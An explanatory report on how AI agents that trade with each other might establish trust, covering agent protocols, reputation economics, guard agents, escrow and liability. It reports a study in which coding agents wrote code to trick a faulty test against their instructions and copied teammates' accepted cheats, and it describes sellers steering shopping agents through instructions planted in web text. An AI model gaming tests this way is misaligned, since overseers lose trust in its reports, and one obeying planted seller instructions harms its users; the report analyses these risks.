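Agents already have this kind of delivery. *On AI Agent Communication*, a set of slides from the Internet Research Task Force, points out that agents' messages generally travel over HTTPS, the encrypted protocol of the web. Agents still lack agreement on what messages mean and a reason to believe them, neither of which TCP/IP ever provided.

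Researchers tried to standardise the meaning of agents' messages long before language models. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), founded in 1996, published a language in which each message had a declared purpose, such as to inform, request, propose or accept a proposal. Agents could also state which vocabulary they were using. A shop's agent using FIPA's language would mark "€54" as an offer or as information, while in A2A the price may just appear in a sentence.

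FIPA's language spread little beyond research and specialised systems. Agreeing on vocabularies took a lot of work, and the web offered simpler ways to connect programs. Under FIPA's definitions, an agent was also supposed to inform another only of things it believed, but the receiver had no way to check those beliefs. Language models partly solve the vocabulary problem, because they can interpret messages without a vocabulary agreed in advance, but they don't help the receiver check what the sender believes. They also bring back ambiguity, which may be why AP2 and UCP use fixed fields when money is involved.

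The history of internet security supports Buhler's comparison, perhaps better than he intended. According to the IRTF slides, the internet's early designers left security out because they didn't yet understand the threats. The ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, switched to TCP/IP in 1983, but the first widely used encryption for web traffic came only in 1995. Even now, a website's certificate proves who controls its address, but a fraudster can get one too. Agent protocols are following a similar path more quickly. MCP's designers were still closing a gap in its authorisation rules in July 2026, while AP2's designers assumed from the start that an agent might be an attacker.

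Engineers have also split up what Buhler described as one requirement. Splunk's *The Agent Economy* describes four layers: MCP for tools, A2A for contact between agents, a layer for payment and, at the top, one for identity and trust. The top layer is the least settled. International Privacy Machines, which promotes its own framework, claims in *Designing Human-Centric Decentralized Digital Infrastructure for the AGI Era* that no protocol can show who is responsible for an agent, what it may do or how to identify it. That is too strong, since an AP2 mandate sets limits on a purchase and a signed card can identify an agent's publisher, but it is true that no common protocol covers all three for everything an agent does. Gebauer's *Internet Agent Communication Protocol* (2026) proposes a complete system built around identity, but it is one person's draft and not a standard.

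TCP/IP became valuable because almost everyone used it, and open standards for agents could be valuable for the same reason. If ten shopping assistants each need a custom connection to ten thousand shops, developers have to build 100,000 connections. With a shared protocol, each assistant and each shop needs only one. Catena Labs' *How AI Uses Money* warns that early choices compound and that agent commerce could split into incompatible silos. Catena has a stake in this argument because it is building a financial institution on open protocols, but the risk is real. A company that owns both the most popular assistant and the only way to sell through it could charge shops as much as they are willing to pay.

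Closed systems have advantages too. A single company can vet sellers, refund buyers and change its rules quickly when a new fraud appears, and many users may care more about getting a refund than about which protocol handled their purchase. Open standards also don't guarantee open markets, because a shop can support A2A and still turn away every agent except those of its partners.

Information protocols are converging. IBM merged its agent protocol into A2A in August 2025, and direct competitors help develop both A2A and MCP. Payment protocols are more divided, because whoever controls the checkout can take a share of each sale.

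## How could AI agents that trade with each other establish trust?

Buhler expected security and trust to matter even more among agents than among people, and investors are already funding parts of the industry he predicted. Help Net Security's *AI agents are changing where cybersecurity seed funding lands* (2026) describes vendors that open single-use, identity-checked channels for people and agents, and mentions a working assumption that company networks have ten agents for every human. Sequoia Capital, Buhler's firm, says in *Partnering with Cymphony* that the company that lets businesses "say yes to agents" is a precondition for the rest of AI, though Sequoia is an investor in Cymphony.

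Products like these mainly help a business control what agents do on its own systems. A buyer dealing with a stranger's agent also needs other kinds of help.

### What a buyer needs to know

Suppose an unknown supplier's agent offers a buyer a thousand valves for €40,000. A digital signature can prove that the offer came from that agent, and a credential or payment mandate can show whether the supplier authorised the deal. Tests and past results provide some evidence of whether the agent is competent, for instance whether it knows which valve fits which pipe. It is much harder to establish whether the agent will be honest when lying would be profitable. Someone also has to bear the loss if the valves never arrive, and a buyer with a reliable refund guarantee needs to know very little about the seller.

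Buhler's phrase "security and trust" covers all of this, but progress on one part may not improve another. An agent that cheats its trading partners can still sign every message correctly, and it does more harm if it is more competent.

Honesty is especially hard to judge in an AI agent, because a buyer can't safely assume that it wants money and fears prison, or anything equivalent, as a human seller usually does. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare training an agent with writing a contract, because no contract covers every situation and no developer can specify a goal so completely that the agent has nothing left to interpret. They conclude that agents do optimise, but "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". They also cite research that casts doubt on whether language models have stable preferences.

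Agents could in theory avoid the problem by reading each other's code, as Hadfield and Koh discuss. In a single deal where each side gains by cheating, whatever the other does, both sides could use a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Neither would then gain by switching to a program that cheats, because the other would stop cooperating. But each side has to know that the code it sees is the code that will run, and reading the billions of numbers in a language model doesn't show how it will behave. Companies also have good reasons to keep their agents' instructions private. Most traders will therefore have to rely on older methods, starting with reputation.

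### When a good reputation is worth keeping

A reputation deters cheating if future trade is worth more than the cheat. Take some invented numbers. An agent earns 2 dollars a round from honest trade, and each round's income is worth 95% as much as the previous round's, because money later is worth less and the agent might stop trading. From the next round on, honest trade is worth

2 × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + …) = 2 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 38 dollars.

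If a one-off cheat brings in an extra 20 dollars but ends all future trade, the agent does better by staying honest.

Suppose a new identity costs 1 dollar and traders treat newcomers like everyone else. The agent can take the 20 dollars, buy a new name and keep the 38 dollars of future trade. It can do the same next round. To make cheating unprofitable, traders would have to offer newcomers no profit and nothing worth stealing for 14 rounds. But an honest newcomer would have to wait just as long and would lose about half the value of its future trade.

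In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (1999) analysed this problem for the early internet. In their model, players meet in random pairs each round. Each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 points and the victim loses 1. Everyone can look up what each name has done before. If players can't change names, punishing whoever cheated in the previous round keeps almost everyone cooperating.

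That punishment is useless if players can change their names for free. Players could instead threaten to stop cooperating altogether after any cheat, but in a large group someone would soon cheat, by mistake or out of malice, and cooperation would collapse. A sturdier arrangement is for newcomers to "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players who sometimes cheat them. Established players then have a reason to keep their names, since changing them would mean being treated as newcomers again. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population with occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does significantly better.

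If a share α of the players leaves each round and newcomers replace them, the average payoff is about

1 − α / (2 − α)

of what full cooperation would bring. This comes to 97% when 5% of players leave each round, but only 86% when 25% do. Turnover could be high among agents, since a company may launch one for an afternoon's work and then delete it.

An entry fee would also make new names expensive, but a fee large enough to deter a rich cheat may exclude honest traders who are poor. If traders instead posted a bond that they lost for cheating, an authority would have to decide who cheated. Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person a single name for each marketplace. An intermediary checks that the person hasn't had one before, then signs the new name without seeing it, as one could sign a letter inside a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The person stays anonymous but can't start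 again under another name. With agents, the limit would have to apply to the person or company they act for, because a company can create as many agents as it likes.

The most prominent attempt at a shared record for agents is ERC-8004, a standard for the Ethereum blockchain. According to Singh (2026), people from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed it in August 2025. It defines three registries, which record agents' identities, what clients report about them, and whether independent validators checked their work. The announcement of *ERC-8004* presents it as a trust layer for A2A that lets agents from different organisations deal with each other without already having trust between them.

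Ethereum's *ERC-8004* standard makes records easier to share, but it doesn't make new names expensive. It also makes identities transferable, so a company can sell an agent along with its customer base, but a cheat can also buy a respected name. Reviews can be unreliable too. *ERC-8004* suggests attaching proof of payment to them, which stops people from reviewing sellers they never paid, but a seller can still buy from itself and leave glowing reviews. Honest customers may also withhold bad reviews. Friedman and Resnick mention an eBay seller who, after a mix-up, sent a buyer more than the purchase price and asked them not to post a negative comment.

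### What a past record can predict

Even an accurate record can mislead if the agent earned it under different conditions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents and six frontier models. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one automated test was faulty, so correct code failed it. An agent could report the fault or accept the failure, but it could pass only by writing code to trick the test, which its instructions forbade.

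Working alone, agents using one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed what teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. With the same model and the same rule against cheating, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

A reputation registry would have given the solo agents a good score, but that score would have been almost useless for predicting how they would behave in a team, even with thousands more solo tasks behind it. A useful record would have to include the conditions of each job, such as which other agents' work the agent could see and who checked the result.

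A registry might even spread bad conduct, since it is a shared record of what other agents did and got away with. If it shows that a supplier padded an invoice and the customer paid, other agents may take this as permission. This is a guess, because Vaid studied code, not trade. In the experiments, correcting the record reduced copying but did not stop it. The rate fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

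The results also complicate Buhler's wish for persistent agents. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39%. A buyer might therefore be safer with a new copy that has the records of past deals than with an experienced agent that remembers everything.

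Whether an agent cheats also depends heavily on its model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. A buyer could learn more from knowing which model runs an agent than from the agent's customer ratings, but the ranking of models may change with the task. Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

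These experiments don't show how often trading agents would cheat, because every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most cases, and the agents had no customers to lose. But they do suggest that the reputation calculation is incomplete. It assumes that an agent weighs the gain from cheating against lost trade, whereas these agents responded strongly to a label on someone else's work.

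### Agents that guard other agents

In his August 2025 talk, Buhler imagined a more active defence. By Tonuno's account, multiple security agents would protect each person and each agent, without the space and cost limits of human bodyguards. Companies already sell fleets of security agents for corporate networks. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a Nebulock product whose agents can start an investigation when a new software flaw becomes public or when a human analyst asks them to check a suspicion.

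In trade, guards would be especially useful against manipulation. A shopping agent reads web pages, emails and product descriptions written by strangers, and language models don't reliably separate text they should evaluate from instructions they should follow. A dishonest seller can therefore steer the purchase by putting instructions in that text. A guard that sees only the user's limits and the proposed payment is much harder to manipulate, because it never reads what the seller wrote. It could stop a payment that goes to an unfamiliar account or is far above the market price, but it couldn't tell whether the supplier has the goods in stock.

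Manipulation can also harm people who aren't part of the deal. Hadfield and Koh point out that agents' mistakes needn't distort prices in a large market if the mistakes are independent and average out. But if a trick pushes millions of agents toward the same marketplace, prices may stop reflecting what people want.

Guards are cheap compared with people, but their costs add up. If an agent spends 10 cents of computing on a purchase and each guard spends 1 cent checking it, a hundred guards would raise the total to $1.10. The extra dollar hardly matters when buying €40,000 of valves, but it rules out buying a weather report for a fraction of a cent. False alarms add up as well. If each guard wrongly blocks one honest deal in a thousand, and any guard can stop a deal, a hundred independent guards would block almost one in ten honest deals.

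The guards also have to differ. Three guards that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 0.1% if their mistakes were independent. But if 5% of attacks exploit a weakness that all guards share, even a thousand guards will miss those attacks. Guards that run on the same model, or read the same misleading text, are likely to share many weaknesses.

Specialised models might help. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Corma* describes a company that trains a model for defensive security agents by having it play against attackers in simulated company networks. Sequoia, which has invested in Corma, claims that the model costs much less to run than general-purpose ones. It compares the work to chess, because the defender either suffers a breach or doesn't. Fraud in trade rarely has such a clear result. If the valves arrive late, the supplier may have lied about the stock or just had bad luck,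 so it is harder to train a guard to recognise dishonesty. And if most companies buy the same specialised guard, they will again share its weaknesses.

Dan Lahav, co-founder of the security company Irregular, is more worried about agents manipulating each other. In a podcast from Sequoia Capital, another of Irregular's investors, he predicts that anomaly detection will soon stop working. Anomaly detection flags departures from normal behavior, which are hard to identify when agents find a new way to do each task.

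Catching a cheat may not be enough to stop other agents from cheating either. Vaid added an AI reviewer that approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 workers still cheated after seeing the cheats in the record, nearly always labelled as rejected. Warnings from honest agents worked better. When a team had one cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the record showed a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Guards should therefore keep rejected work out of other agents' sight and explain what was wrong with it before anyone accepts it.

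### Limiting the loss

Escrow limits how much a buyer can lose to a dishonest stranger, because a third party holds the payment until the seller delivers. This works well when delivery is easy to check. A developer replying to the announcement of *ERC-8004* describes AgentChain, a system for buying computation. The client deposits the payment, and the worker puts up collateral and returns a result, which anyone can challenge for a limited time. If someone does, the two sides narrow their disagreement to a single step of the computation, which takes 11 rounds for four billion steps. The system checks that step and takes the loser's deposit. Nobody can check a delivery of a thousand valves by rerunning it, so an ordinary escrow service needs someone to inspect the goods and settle disputes.

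A clearing house, as used in financial markets, goes further by stepping between buyer and seller, so that each deals only with the clearing house and needn't assess the other. It collects collateral from both and covers the loss if one defaults. This works well for standard contracts with a market price, such as a promise to deliver a tonne of copper in March, but poorly for custom work, where the clearing house couldn't easily value the loss. It also concentrates risk in one institution, whose failure could hurt everyone.

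Insurance could cover more kinds of loss, and the ERC-8004 specification mentions insurance pools as a service that companies might build on its records. Shared models are a serious problem for insurance too. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 agents, each with a 1% chance a year of causing a 1,000-dollar loss. If the losses are independent, claims will average 100,000 dollars a year and rarely exceed 130,000. If all the agents run on the same model and fail together once a century, the average is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and then 10 million dollars at once. It would need far more capital and would have to charge higher premiums to cover the cost.

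Human approval makes sense for large and unusual deals but is impractical for small, frequent ones. A person who spends 20 seconds on each deal can approve only 180 an hour, and will probably stop reading carefully long before the 180th.

Legal liability gives the principal a reason to choose good agents and supervise them, without anyone having to work out the agents' goals. However, lawsuits are slow and expensive, especially across borders, and few people will sue over something as small as a broken kettle. Easily replaced identities are also a problem in law, because a fraudster can close one company and open another.

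The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is looking for technical ways to make agreements easier through its Scaling Trust programme. In the programme's thesis, Obadia (2026) argues that AI is rapidly making it easier to find partners, negotiate terms and enforce agreements. He pictures many agents that hold their principals' private information and negotiate and verify on their behalf. Easier verification would help with nearly every remedy here, from releasing escrow to settling insurance claims. But Obadia also imagines agents as faithful representatives that keep adapting to their principals' preferences, and Hadfield and Koh say nobody can take that for granted.

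### Who answers for the agent

Buhler's view of trust seems to have shifted. In May 2025, he expected agents to judge each other's reliability. In an essay that Sequoia Capital published in September 2026, he argues that the paid work humans will keep longest is having desires, choosing what to pursue, answering for that choice and earning other people's trust. He gives the example of a treaty, which a machine may write but a person will have to sign.

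The two views are compatible if agents assess risk while their principals are responsible for the results. Banks already use software to estimate whether a borrower will repay, and the bank bears the loss if the estimate is wrong. Similarly, a supplier's agent could decide that a buyer can be trusted to pay €40,000, and the supplier would lose the money if the agent was wrong. The buyer would trust the supplier to honor its agent's promises.

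This arrangement also makes reputation work better. The record would belong to the supplier, which usually can't change its name as easily as an agent can, and any penalty would fall on people who care about losing money. But agents would have less independence than the 2025 forecast suggests, because an agent with no known principal would get little credit, however well it had behaved. The arrangement also requires a loose reading of "choosing", because the shopping agent in Buhler's August 2025 talk picks the product itself and the user only sets the budget and the limits.

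Buhler would still need to specify who signs what. A user might approve every purchase or only a monthly budget, which give very different amounts of protection. He would also need a rule for chains of agents. If a courier hired by the warehouse's agent loses the valves, the buyer needs to know which company to claim from. Finally, he would need to say how much money a principal must set aside or carry in insurance, because a buyer can't collect anything from a shell company with no assets, even if it signed.
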